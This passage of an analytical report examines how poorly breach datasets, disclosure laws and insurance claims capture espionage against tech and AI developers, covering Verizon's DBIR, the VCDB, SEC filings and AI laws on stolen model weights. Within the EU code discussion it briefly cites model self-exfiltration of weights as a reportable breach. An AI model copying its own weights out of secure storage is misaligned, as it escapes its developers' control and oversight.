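States presumably spied on some small organisations that year. Verizon probably recorded none because it usually doesn't know how large an espionage victim is. It doesn't know the victim's size in about two-thirds of all breaches, and it classes only 466 as breaches of large organisations. Even if all 466 were espionage, at least 1,890 of the 2,360 espionage cases must involve victims of unknown size. Among utilities, Verizon knew the size of only 64 of the 597 victims.

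Verizon seems to know the victim's size more often in ransomware cases than in other breaches. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew were small businesses. The number of recorded small-business breaches also rose by about 4,300 between the two editions, close to the increase of about 4,650 in ransomware breaches. The small-business figures therefore probably describe mainly ransomware breaches, and the absence of espionage in them isn't good evidence that states ignore companies the size of a 300-employee AI developer.

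### Is it still better to pool the data?

Verizon defends its method by arguing that a security company can describe its own cases in detail but sees only the victims who hire it. Verizon combines data from response firms, police and insurers, and hopes to get a more accurate picture than any of them could alone.

Pooling cases from different contributors is useful for some purposes. An insurer sees many ransomware claims and few espionage cases, while Mandiant's clients call it in for targeted attacks. Combining their cases shows more of the methods attackers use than either set alone, and a method that appears in both is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's clients. Pooling also lets Verizon study industries in which any single contributor would have only a few victims.

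Combining data from many contributors works less well for the espionage share. Biases cancel out only if they point in different directions, and late discovery removes espionage cases from every contributor's files. Where the biases do differ, the result depends on how many cases each contributor sends. If an insurer sends 5,000 ransomware cases and a national agency sends 50 espionage cases, espionage makes up about 1% of the pool. If the insurer sends 500 cases the next year and the agency again sends 50, the share is about 9%. Verizon tried to limit this problem in the 2025 edition by sampling the ransomware cases. It can weight some of its other data, such as internet scans and phishing tests, so that every organisation counts equally, but it describes no such weighting for breaches.

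## What does the open VERIS Community Database contain, and whom does it miss?

Anyone can download the individual cases in the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), see how Verizon chose them and correct for some of those choices. Outsiders can't reweight the breaches in the DBIR this way, because Verizon publishes only totals. The VCDB still covers only events that somebody made public, so it misses companies that kept a theft quiet and companies that never noticed one.

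Verizon launched the database in 2013 with more than 1,200 incidents taken from the US Department of Health and Human Services, state attorneys general, news reports and press releases. Most dated from 2012 and 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VERIS*, and nearly half came from the health department. Verizon warned users at the time that this biased the data towards the health sector. The department's list covers breaches of patient data, so a chip designer that lost its drawings to a spy would not appear on it.

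Verizon has also tried asking organisations to submit their own incidents anonymously through a web application, but *Announcing veriscommunity.net* (2017) called the amount and quality of the submissions "underwhelming". Some were tests and others were bogus, including one about a meteor strike that had supposedly led to malware infections. The VCDB relies on published reports instead.

### From a news story to a record

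The project runs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and keep lists of tasks, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone with an account can propose a case by searching for the victim's name, to check that the case isn't already listed, and opening a new issue. A coder then claims the issue, reads the public sources, fills in an online form based on VERIS and closes the issue. If too little is known, the issue gets a tag and waits for more details. Verizon runs its validation rules on the finished forms when it exports them in batches. Its VCDB guidelines restrict coders to public information, so an engineer who knows about an unannounced theft at work cannot add it.

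The documentation for ThreatQ, a security product, reproduces part of one finished record, on the ransomware outbreak that hit British hospitals in May 2017. The excerpt includes the issue number, a long summary from the news and a label showing that Verizon had picked the case for its connection to health. The record's creation date is 25 October 2017, so even one of that year's best-known attacks took about five months to enter the database.

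Coders must also decide whether the attacker obtained any data. They enter "yes" if there is direct or strong circumstantial evidence, "potentially" if there is reason to suspect it but no hard evidence, and "no" otherwise.

A stolen password, however, always counts as disclosed data, so a spy who tricks one employee into revealing a password and gets no further has caused a breach under these rules. Because a count of espionage breaches in the VCDB could include such cases, anyone counting thefts of secrets has to check what kind of data the attacker took.

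### Which events become public

News stories about breaches often begin with an official announcement. *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024) found that healthcare was particularly well represented in such stories and that journalists often got their material from police, public attorneys and data protection authorities. This fits how personal data leaks come to light. A hospital that loses 40,000 patient files has to tell the patients and the authorities, so reporters can learn the hospital's name and how many files it lost.

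Reports of espionage often lack a named victim and a countable loss. Google's account of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, for example, identifies victims only by industry. Verizon lets coders leave the victim's name blank, so the campaign could still be entered in the VCDB, but a coder would not know how many incidents to record or which country and company size to enter for each. The damage would also be hard to count, because a copied code repository has no figure comparable to 40,000 affected patients.

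Many of the events that become public are not break-ins. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) used a version of the database with 5,856 reports, of which 1,655 involved hacking and 439 involved malware. Some involved both, so 1,795 reports, or 31%, involved at least one. The rest had other causes in VERIS, such as employees' mistakes, misuse of access and physical theft. An analyst who calculated espionage's share of the whole database would therefore be including incidents such as lost laptops in the total, as well as criminal hacking.

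### Size and coverage

The database grew quickly at first, then slowed. By March 2018 it held 7,834 records, and coders had added roughly 1,400 a year since the launch. A year later it held 8,198, according to verisr2's *vcdb* (2019), a copy prepared for statistical software. *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-Commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods* (2025) used a version with 9,911 incidents from 1984 to 2023. Coders added at most about 450 records a year between those two versions. Even the larger version has fewer than half as many incidents as the 2026 DBIR has breaches.

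Because of this slowdown, a drop in recorded espionage after 2018 could mean only that coders had processed fewer cases. Few people outside Verizon do much of this work, despite the database's name. *Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity* (2020) reports that the project's own team and a small number of partner organisations supplied most of the data.

The most recent years are also likely to be the least complete, because VERIS recommends dating an incident from the first compromise, as *When to Invest in Security?* notes. The 9,911-record version includes incidents from 2023, but coders may not have finished recording that year's incidents.

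The statistics on Verizon's project page stop at 13 January 2018 and include neither a current healthcare share nor a count of espionage cases. A user can calculate both from the files by filtering on industry and motive. Coders nearly always enter an industry, but many records have no motive, so the espionage count is much less reliable than the healthcare share.

### Can the records show who did what to whom?

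Aziz, Lee and Akkuzu of the University of Portsmouth measured how much of each VCDB record coders had filled in. *Evaluating the Quantity of Incident-Related Information in an Open Cyber Security Dataset* asked whether the database could show "who did what to which asset or victim, and with what result and impact". The researchers downloaded the version of 15 March 2018, removed records with input errors and checked the remaining 7,210.

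| Field | Records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Action, such as hacking or error | 100% |
| Actor: internal, external or partner | 97% |
| Victim's name or identifier | 96% |
| Affected asset | 90% |
| Number of data records affected | 56% |
| Motive | 50% |
| More specific type of actor | 38% |
| Coder's confidence in the information | 8.5% |
| Estimated cost of the incident | 0.83% |

Aziz and colleagues concluded that they could tell who did what to which asset, and with what result, in about 90% of cases. But "who" means only whether the actor was an insider, an outsider or a business partner. To identify state espionage, an analyst also needs the specific type of actor and the motive. At most 38% of the records, about 2,740, have both, and the true number could be much lower. The study also checked only whether a field had an entry, and coders can enter "unknown" in VERIS.

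The researchers attribute the missing information about impact to organisations' reluctance to report it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the coders also worked from public documents, and Verizon tells them to put correctness and consistency ahead of completeness. They aren't supposed to read dozens of articles for one more detail if it isn't worth the time. A blank motive field can therefore mean that the victim didn't know the motive, that it didn't tell anyone, that reporters left it out or that the coder stopped looking, and the blank doesn't show which.

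Filtering by the coder's confidence would not help much, because only about 600 records had a rating, and keeping only those would discard more than 90% of the cases.

### Separating the random cases from the chosen ones

Coders have never processed every issue. By January 2018 people had opened 10,778 issues, about 2,900 more than the number of records two months later. Some issues were presumably duplicates or too vague to code. According to Verizon's project page, *The VERIS Community Database*, coders pick most issues at random, with a preference for those from the last year, but deliberately select healthcare cases and some "priority" cases.

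A field called "plus.sub_source" identifies the cases that were chosen deliberately. Its value is "phidbr" for healthcare and "priority" for priority cases, a category that the page does not define. The first label probably refers to Verizon's *protected health information data breach report*, which combined DBIR incidents with cases from the VCDB. Verizon has continued to use the database to study healthcare breaches. In July 2021 Widup (2021), who co-wrote the DBIR, presented VCDB figures on breaches since the previous November.

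The project page also gives the number of issues of each kind, so users can adjust the coded cases to match. The last column here shows the remainder.

| Year | All issues | Healthcare selection | Priority selection | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,199 | 0 | 11 | 1,188 |
| 2014 | 3,885 | 30 | 113 | 3,742 |
| 2015 | 1,844 | 197 | 47 | 1,600 |
| 2016 | 1,996 | 516 | 75 | 1,405 |
| 2017 | 1,826 | 455 | 75 | 1,296 |

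The healthcare selection made up about a quarter of the issues in 2016 and 2017. Its share of the coded cases could be much larger, because coders sought these issues out and took only a sample of the others. To correct for this, a user gives every coded case a weight:

**weight = issues in the group ÷ coded cases in the group**

Suppose coders processed all 516 healthcare issues and all 75 priority issues from 2016, but only 281 of the other 1,405. Each healthcare or priority case then has a weight of 1, and each of the 281 has a weight of 5. Suppose also that 15 of the priority cases and 3 of the 281 were espionage. The coding and espionage figures are invented.

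Without weights, espionage makes up 18 of 872 cases, or 2.1%. Keeping only the random cases gives 3 of 281, or 1.1%, which is too low because it discards all the priority cases. With weights, the 3 random espionage cases count as 15, so espionage makes up 30 of 1,996 cases, or 1.5%. This is the best estimate for the full list of issues, but it depends heavily on a few cases. One more espionage case among the 281 would raise it to almost 1.8%.

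Verizon's published table ends in January 2018, so a user would have to count each group again for issues opened later. The preference for recent cases is harder to correct for because its strength is not given on the page. If "the last year" refers to when the attack took place, espionage that is revealed years later, for example in an indictment, is less likely to be included.

Weighting makes the coded cases resemble the list of issues, which contains only events that somebody saw in public and thought worth adding. If spies broke into 50 technology companies in 2016 and only two cases reached the news, no weight based on this list can recover the other 48. The weighted figure is also still a share of incidents, not a rate. In Verizon's *Appendices* (2024), HALOCK Security Labs and the Center for Internet Security, which use the VCDB for risk assessment, acknowledge the same limit. They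 combine how often a type of asset appears in the database with how well a company protects it, and call the result an "expectancy" score rather than a "probability" because it has no time period and assumes that an incident of some kind will happen.

### What an open file with names makes possible

Outsiders can check individual cases more easily in the VERIS Community Database than in any other source described so far. Nearly all the records name the victim, and Aziz and colleagues found a reference, usually a web address, in 94% of them. A reader who doubts that a case was espionage can open the reference and see what the coder relied on. An analyst with a list of known state intrusions at technology companies can also search for each victim by name.

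Victims' names also let researchers add information from other sources. *STRisk* (2024) combined the VCDB with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse archive and found 795 separate hacking incidents between January 2016 and September 2019. It then compared the victims with organisations that had no recorded breach, using outside measures of their security and reputation. *STRisk* argues that combining the two sources reduces the number of missing incidents. This is true for public incidents that only one source had recorded, but a company that kept a theft secret would be missing from both and could be counted as a non-victim.

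The files can also be sorted by industry. The e-commerce study used industry codes and words such as "checkout" and "shop" to extract 1,866 relevant cases from the 9,911. An analyst could select cases at software and chip companies in much the same way, then read them one by one to help fill in the missing motives.

Merging the VCDB with other datasets can make espionage harder to find. To make their sources compatible, Guo and colleagues sorted incidents into data breaches, privacy violations, extortion or fraud, IT errors, and "other". A stolen chip design would probably be classed as a data breach, like a leaked customer list. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need the original VCDB record, which has separate fields for motive and type of data.

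## When must a company report that its secrets were stolen?

Companies seldom announce a theft unless they have to. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that requires companies to report stolen trade secrets. Most reporting rules are meant to protect people whose personal data has leaked, while others are meant to protect investors or keep essential services running. A company has to report a theft of secrets only if the theft also falls under one of these rules.

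The table compares six of these rules. HIPAA is the American health-privacy law, GDPR is the EU's data-protection law, and NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services. Item 1.05 is a section of Form 8-K, which companies listed in the United States use to announce major events to investors. CIRCIA is the American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The details of the state laws come from *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023).

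| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Is the notice public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Breach of unsecured patient data | 500 patients for a prompt report to the health department; smaller breaches go in a yearly report | 60 days from discovery | Yes, from 500 patients |
| US state laws | Breach of residents' personal information | For notice to the attorney general, from one resident to more than 1,000; some states require none | "Without unreasonable delay", or 30 to 60 days | In 17 states (June 2023) |
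| GDPR Article 33 | Breach of personal data | Any, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | No |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Important to a reasonable investor | Four business days after that judgement | Yes |
| NIS2 | Incident with a significant impact on a service | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | No |
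| CIRCIA (rule not final) | Substantial incident at a critical-infrastructure company | In the 2024 proposal, includes a substantial loss of confidentiality | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No |

### Where personal data decides

If a spy copies a developer's weights and training code but touches no files about patients, customers or staff, HIPAA and the state laws don't apply. If the spy also copies a mailbox that contains employees' social security numbers, the company may have to write to those employees and to one or more attorneys general. The letters would be about the social security numbers and wouldn't have to mention the weights. A notification archive would list the intrusion as a small leak of staff data.

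It is less clear whether GDPR requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the weights, stealing the weights might count as a breach of personal data. Even then, the developer wouldn't have to tell the regulator if it decided that the theft was unlikely to put those people at risk.

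NIS2's reporting duty doesn't depend on personal data, but its general test concerns disruption and damage, and quietly copying files doesn't interrupt a company's operations. A more detailed regulation, which the European Commission adopted in October 2024, treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause the theft of the company's trade secrets. It covers cloud providers, data-centre operators and several other kinds of digital business. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, though that is open to argument. It would report to a national authority or incident-response team, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would receive only anonymised summaries.

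CIRCIA could become the broadest American reporting rule. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have to report any substantial loss of confidentiality, whatever kind of data the intruder took. The law applies to companies in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including information technology, so it could cover a large AI developer. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is writing the rule, missed Congress's deadline of autumn 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA then aimed for May 2026. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the next target. The rule was still not final on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that it might be taking shape after public meetings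 in June. Even under a final rule, individual reports would stay confidential, and the public would see only CISA's anonymised summaries.

### Do more notices mean more breaches?

Changes in these laws can make breaches look more common than before. Avanzi and colleagues call the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones the "reporting propensity". If 1,000 breaches occur every year and a new law raises the propensity from 10% to 30%, reports triple from 100 to 300. Something like this happened in Australia, where official figures cited by Avanzi and colleagues show that notifications rose by 712% from the last year of voluntary reporting to the first year of compulsory reporting.

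In the United States, California has required companies to report larger breaches to its attorney general since January 2012, Washington since July 2015, Oregon since January 2016 and Delaware since April 2018. California's attorney general supplied almost 10% of the records in the older part of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's archive. As each state's requirement took effect, the number of breaches entering the archive could rise even if the number of attacks did not.

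States also set different reporting thresholds. Indiana requires a report of every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires one only when a breach affects more than 500 residents. Only 7% of the breaches that Indiana publishes affected more than 500 of its residents, compared with 90% of those that Washington publishes. A combined count from the two lists therefore depends on both thresholds.

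To get around these problems, Avanzi and colleagues used the attorneys general's lists directly. They chose the eight states that publish both the date of the breach and the date of the report: California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. They dropped breaches that occurred before the state required reporting or before its published list began, and divided the rest into 15 groups by state and number of residents affected. The data run from 2012 to 2021, but several states' records start much later.

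They then had to allow for breaches that companies had not yet reported. Insurers have the same problem with late claims and solve it with a run-off triangle, a table with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for each quarter in which reports arrived. Older rows are nearly complete, while recent ones are mostly empty. The basic model fills the gaps with:

**expected reports = α(i) × β(j)**

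Here α(i) reflects how many breaches occurred in quarter i, and β(j) is the proportion of them that companies report in the j-th quarter. Suppose the attorney general has received 60 reports about a recent quarter, and companies had reported 60% of the breaches from older quarters by the same stage. The estimated total is then 100. But if reporting has slowed and the 60 reports cover only 50% of the recent quarter's breaches, the estimate should be 120.

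Avanzi and colleagues therefore let the delay pattern change over time, and they found that delays grew. For breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, the average delay from breach to report rose from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 at the end of 2021. Across the states, the share of breaches that companies reported in the same quarter fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Most states don't publish the date of discovery, so we can't tell from the study whether companies were finding breaches later or taking longer to report them.

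The raw counts fell after 2020, but the number of breaches rose once the researchers added the missing reports. They describe the frequency as fairly stable before 2020 and increasing afterwards. The start dates of the reporting duties can't explain that increase, because the study excludes breaches from before those duties began. Other legal changes might explain part of it, because states have regularly amended their laws, often to widen the definition of personal information, while the study assumes that the tendency to report stays constant within each state. The states' trends are also suspiciously alike. Avanzi and colleagues acknowledge that one breach at a shared supplier, or one affecting residents of several states, could appear in many states' lists.

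The method estimates reporting delays from breaches that were eventually reported, so it can't estimate how many espionage breaches companies never find or never have to report. In the study, companies reported at least 80% of breaches within a year of when they occurred, but the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for more than a year on average.

### Who decides whether a theft is material?

Item 1.05 is the only rule in the table that applies whether or not personal data is involved and also produces a public notice naming the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, introduced it in December 2023. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company makes this decision itself, and must do so "without unreasonable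 delay" after discovering the incident.

Stolen research is hard to judge by this test because the company still has its files and can keep selling its products, and any harm depends on what the thief does with the copy. The company's size also matters, since a theft that would ruin a start-up might be too small to matter to investors in Microsoft or Google. A privately held AI developer usually doesn't file Form 8-K.

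OpenAI was such a company in 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and stolen details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the paper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

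Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI broke a notification law. Item 1.05 did not yet exist, and conversations about model design aren't personal data of the kind that state laws protect. The public learned of the theft about 15 months after the staff did, because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. If OpenAI was right about the hacker, this wasn't state espionage. Outsiders can't check that, and no law-enforcement agency was in a position to investigate at the time.

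### Microsoft and HPE

The first well-known espionage cases under Item 1.05 came a month after the rule took effect. On 19 January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a state-backed group had been reading and copying the emails of some senior leaders and of staff in its cybersecurity, legal and other departments. The intrusion began in late November, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January. Microsoft identified the group as Midnight Blizzard, which the American government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

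Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment, filed five days later about what it believed to be the same group. The intruders had been taking data from some of its mailboxes since May 2023. HPE was notified of this on 12 December and filed 43 days later. It also disclosed that it had been warned in June 2023 that the group had copied some of its SharePoint files. HPE had concluded at the time that this theft had no material effect, and Item 1.05 was not yet in force, so investors learned of it only because HPE later reported the mailbox theft.

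Neither company had decided that its incident was material. Microsoft reported no material effect on its operations and had not yet worked out whether its finances would suffer. HPE's wording was similar. In March, Microsoft amended its filing to say that the group had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Anyone who classified the case from the January filing would have recorded stolen emails but no stolen code.

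Both companies may have filed out of caution. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material, and to announce any others under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary news. If the same incidents happened today, Microsoft and HPE would probably use Item 8.01 or file nothing. Annual counts of Item 1.05 filings therefore mix two reporting practices, much as counts of the state notices do.

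HPE also sent the kind of notice that stolen personal data can trigger. In early 2025, well over a year after the intruders got in, it wrote to a small number of people whose details had been in the stolen mailboxes. State attorneys general also received notice. Someone who read only those letters would learn of a minor privacy breach.

### F5's delayed filing

F5, a network-equipment maker, lost source code and details of unpublished flaws. It announced the theft under Item 1.05 on 15 October 2025, 67 days after it learned of the intruder on 9 August. The rule allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and the Department of Justice made that finding on 12 September.

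Waiting made sense because F5's equipment runs in many large companies and government agencies, and an early announcement might have prompted attackers to look for the flaws before F5 had fixes ready. But such a delay can easily move a theft into a different reporting year. Another 30 days would have pushed the announcement past the end of the period that Verizon's 2026 edition covers.

F5 reported no material effect on its operations and was still assessing the effect on its finances. Later that month it warned investors that it expected some disruption to sales while customers dealt with the incident. The expected disruption came from customers' reaction to a public theft. A developer that kept quiet about losing research secrets might never see a similar effect on sales, so it could more easily conclude that the theft wasn't material.

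### How much must a company reveal?

A company that mentions an intrusion may still leave out the details needed to count it as a theft of secrets. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over how they had described break-ins connected with SolarWinds. Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, which companies used to manage their networks. The four companies had learned in 2020 or 2021 that the group probably behind the backdoor had entered their own systems.

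| Company | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical after two intrusions in which gigabytes of data left its systems | $4 million |
| Avaya | Mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks only in generic terms | $995,000 |
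| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the intruder had taken and how many encrypted credentials it had accessed | $990,000 |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. All four statements predate Item 1.05 and were covered by older rules against misleading investors. A VCDB coder relying on these statements would have had no incident to record for Check Point, only some emails for Avaya, and too little information about the code for Mimecast.

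Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC was second-guessing the victims of an attack and demanding details that investors didn't need. They may have been right about investors, since a list of stolen files might not affect anyone's decision to buy shares, but an analyst needs that kind of detail to tell whether spies took secrets. In November 2025 the SEC dropped its separate case against SolarWinds itself, so companies may now feel less pressure to be specific.

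### What the new AI laws add

Legislators have recently written rules for AI developers that specifically mention model weights. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act.

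| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report stolen weights? | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Apparently yes, without any injury |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
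| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that it occurred | Five days after becoming aware |
| Is the report public? | No | No | No |
| Public totals | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | None required |

The two American laws require developers to report stolen model weights only if a condition is met. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copies a model and uses it for research, or runs it quietly to avoid the cost of training one, the developer has nothing to report under this clause. The theft becomes reportable if someone later uses the stolen model to hurt people, but the developer would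 have to learn that its own weights were involved.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't apply to a theft that has hurt nobody so far, because such a theft isn't yet a critical safety incident under the clause on weights.

Both states also require a report of harm from a "catastrophic risk", but this doesn't cover theft by a human spy with a stolen password. Such a risk can mean more than $1 billion in damage to property, including intangible property, and stolen weights might be worth that much. However, the harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model does something itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer also can't count a fall in its own share value as damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill,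 and New York has the same exclusion.

New York originally went further than California. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered the compromise or release of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* includes unauthorised access to weights in its list of incidents. A government's theft of a powerful model could therefore have qualified before anyone was hurt. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition, which requires death or injury. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

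Both states will publish yearly totals, but neither will count thefts of weights in which nobody is hurt. If spies stole weights from three developers in 2027 without hurting anyone, the clause on weights would require no reports, and a reader of the totals could easily conclude that no thefts occurred. The laws also don't require the totals to separate stolen weights from other incidents, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few developers that even an anonymous case might be recognisable.

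Neither clause mentions stolen research. If a hacker took the contents of OpenAI's forum today, OpenAI wouldn't have to report it to either state under these clauses, because a discussion of how to train a model isn't a set of weights.

### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary defines such exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This covers theft by a foreign spy, even if nobody is injured. Signatories must send a first report even if a breach is only suspected with reasonable likelihood, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter.

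A developer could argue that the wording doesn't require it to report the theft of a model. The duty applies when "the involvement of their model" directly or indirectly led to the breach, and a stolen model arguably didn't lead to its own theft. The glossary also gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, without naming theft of weights. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

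The broader reading seems better to me on the text.

The definition mentions unauthorised actors, which would be unnecessary if only a model's own escape counted. According to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, so stolen research could count as a serious breach, as stolen weights do. But the code doesn't name training methods or experimental results, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover a theft like the one from OpenAI's forum.

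The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the reports confidential, according to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers must publish summaries of some safety documents where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk, and a serious incident can require them to update the underlying report. A published summary might therefore show signs of a theft, but developers may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

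This secrecy matters because the AI Office could calculate something close to a rate. The experts who led the drafting expected the code's safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies reported faithfully for three years and two of them each had model weights stolen once, the AI Office would count two thefts in 30 firm-years, or about 0.07 thefts per firm per year. That figure would rest on very few cases and omit undetected thefts, but the number of firms would be known. The code doesn't require the AI Office to publish the number of thefts or the number of firms.

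## Why do cyber insurance claims contain so little theft of intellectual property?

Insurers mostly pay the cost of dealing with an intrusion and seldom pay for the value of a copied design. The claims studies also have no category for that loss. Claims could still include thefts that never reach a regulator or a newspaper, because they are confidential. A company with no duty to report a theft may still file a claim to recover its losses.

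### How a claim arises

ISO, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced a cyber form for small and mid-sized businesses in 2017. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, reproduces much of the text. A company can collect under this form only if it discovers a covered event, such as a security breach or an extortion threat, during the policy period or a set extension after it. The event must have caused a type of loss listed in the policy, and the loss must exceed the deductible, which the company bears itself. Events that the company knew about before the policy began don't count.

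Late discovery doesn't rule out a claim. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced* (2021) gives an example, for a later ISO form, in which hackers enter a company in April 2018 and the company finds out in February 2021. The policy in force in 2021 applies. A company that found a spy after 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, could therefore still claim, but one that never found the spy would have nothing to file.

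### A stolen chip design

Spies could copy the files for a new chip from its designer's servers and leave the originals in place. The 2017 cyber insurance form has six kinds of cover.

| Cover | What the insurer pays for | After a quiet copy of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Breach expenses | Investigation, legal advice, notices to affected people, call centre, credit monitoring | Perhaps the investigation and legal advice |
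| Extortion | Ransom, negotiators, security advisers | Nothing, because nobody demands money |
| Data restoration | Replacing or restoring lost data and programs | Nothing, because the files are intact |
| Lost income | A stoppage or slowdown of online business | Nothing, because business continues |
| Public relations | Repairing the company's reputation | Some costs, if the theft becomes public |
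| Liability | Lawsuits and regulatory proceedings | Perhaps something, if a customer sues over its own data |

Whether the insurer pays for the investigation depends on how the policy defines the event. One insurer's definition of a computer attack, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes "an unauthorized person gaining access to the computer system". A spy's break-in would meet that definition whatever was taken. Under a policy limited to breaches of personal information, the theft of a chip design wouldn't qualify.

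The insurer wouldn't pay for the research behind the design even if the spies had destroyed it. The form excludes "the cost to duplicate research" that led to the lost data. If the designer had no backup and needed two years to repeat the work, the insurer would pay for blank storage media to replace the old ones, but not for the two years of work. The form also excludes the cost of repairing or improving the company's computer systems, which could be a large part of the bill after a long intrusion.

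Suppose, using invented figures, that the designer has a deductible of $500,000. It spends $900,000 on an investigation, including lawyers, and $6 million on changes to the chip. Over the next five years, it also loses $200 million in sales to a foreign rival that used the stolen files. If its policy covers the investigation, the insurer pays $400,000. A claims database would show a moderately expensive incident response, but not that the company had lost more than $200 million. If the investigation had cost $450,000, the insurer would have paid nothing, and the company might not have filed a claim.

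Older kinds of business insurance are unlikely to cover stolen intellectual property either. Gilford and Rosenthal (2022), in *Insurance for Data Breaches, Cyber Crime, and Unauthorized Privacy Disclosures*, explain that general liability and property policies usually require physical damage to tangible property. American courts disagree about whether lost or corrupted data meets that requirement. In a 2013 Kentucky case, the court held that email addresses stolen from a database weren't tangible property. A property claim for a copied chip design would be even harder to win, because copying doesn't damage the owner's files. Many of these older policies also now expressly exclude cyber losses.

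### Did insurers exclude it or overlook it?

Both ISO forms exclude loss from "any actual or alleged patent or trade secret violation" and name the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the American law that makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, including for a foreign government. The drafters appear to have chosen not to cover such thefts.

It is unclear whether the trade secret exclusion applies only to violations by the policyholder or also to violations against it. It may have been written for companies accused of stealing a competitor's secrets, since it appears in a list with antitrust, racketeering and securities violations. But the 2021 form excludes any loss "arising out of" a trade secret violation, and the cost of investigating a spy arguably arises out of one. Unlike several other exclusions in that form, including those for natural disasters and employment disputes, the trade secret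 exclusion has no exception for losses that result directly from an information security breach. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay even the investigation costs, although I think a policyholder would have a reasonable case for the narrower reading.

The 2017 form also generally excludes crimes by the policyholder's own people. It restores some cover when an employee's dishonesty leads to a security breach, but not for claims that fall under the trade secret exclusion. A claim could therefore be covered if an employee leaked customer records, but not if the employee passed trade secrets to a competitor.

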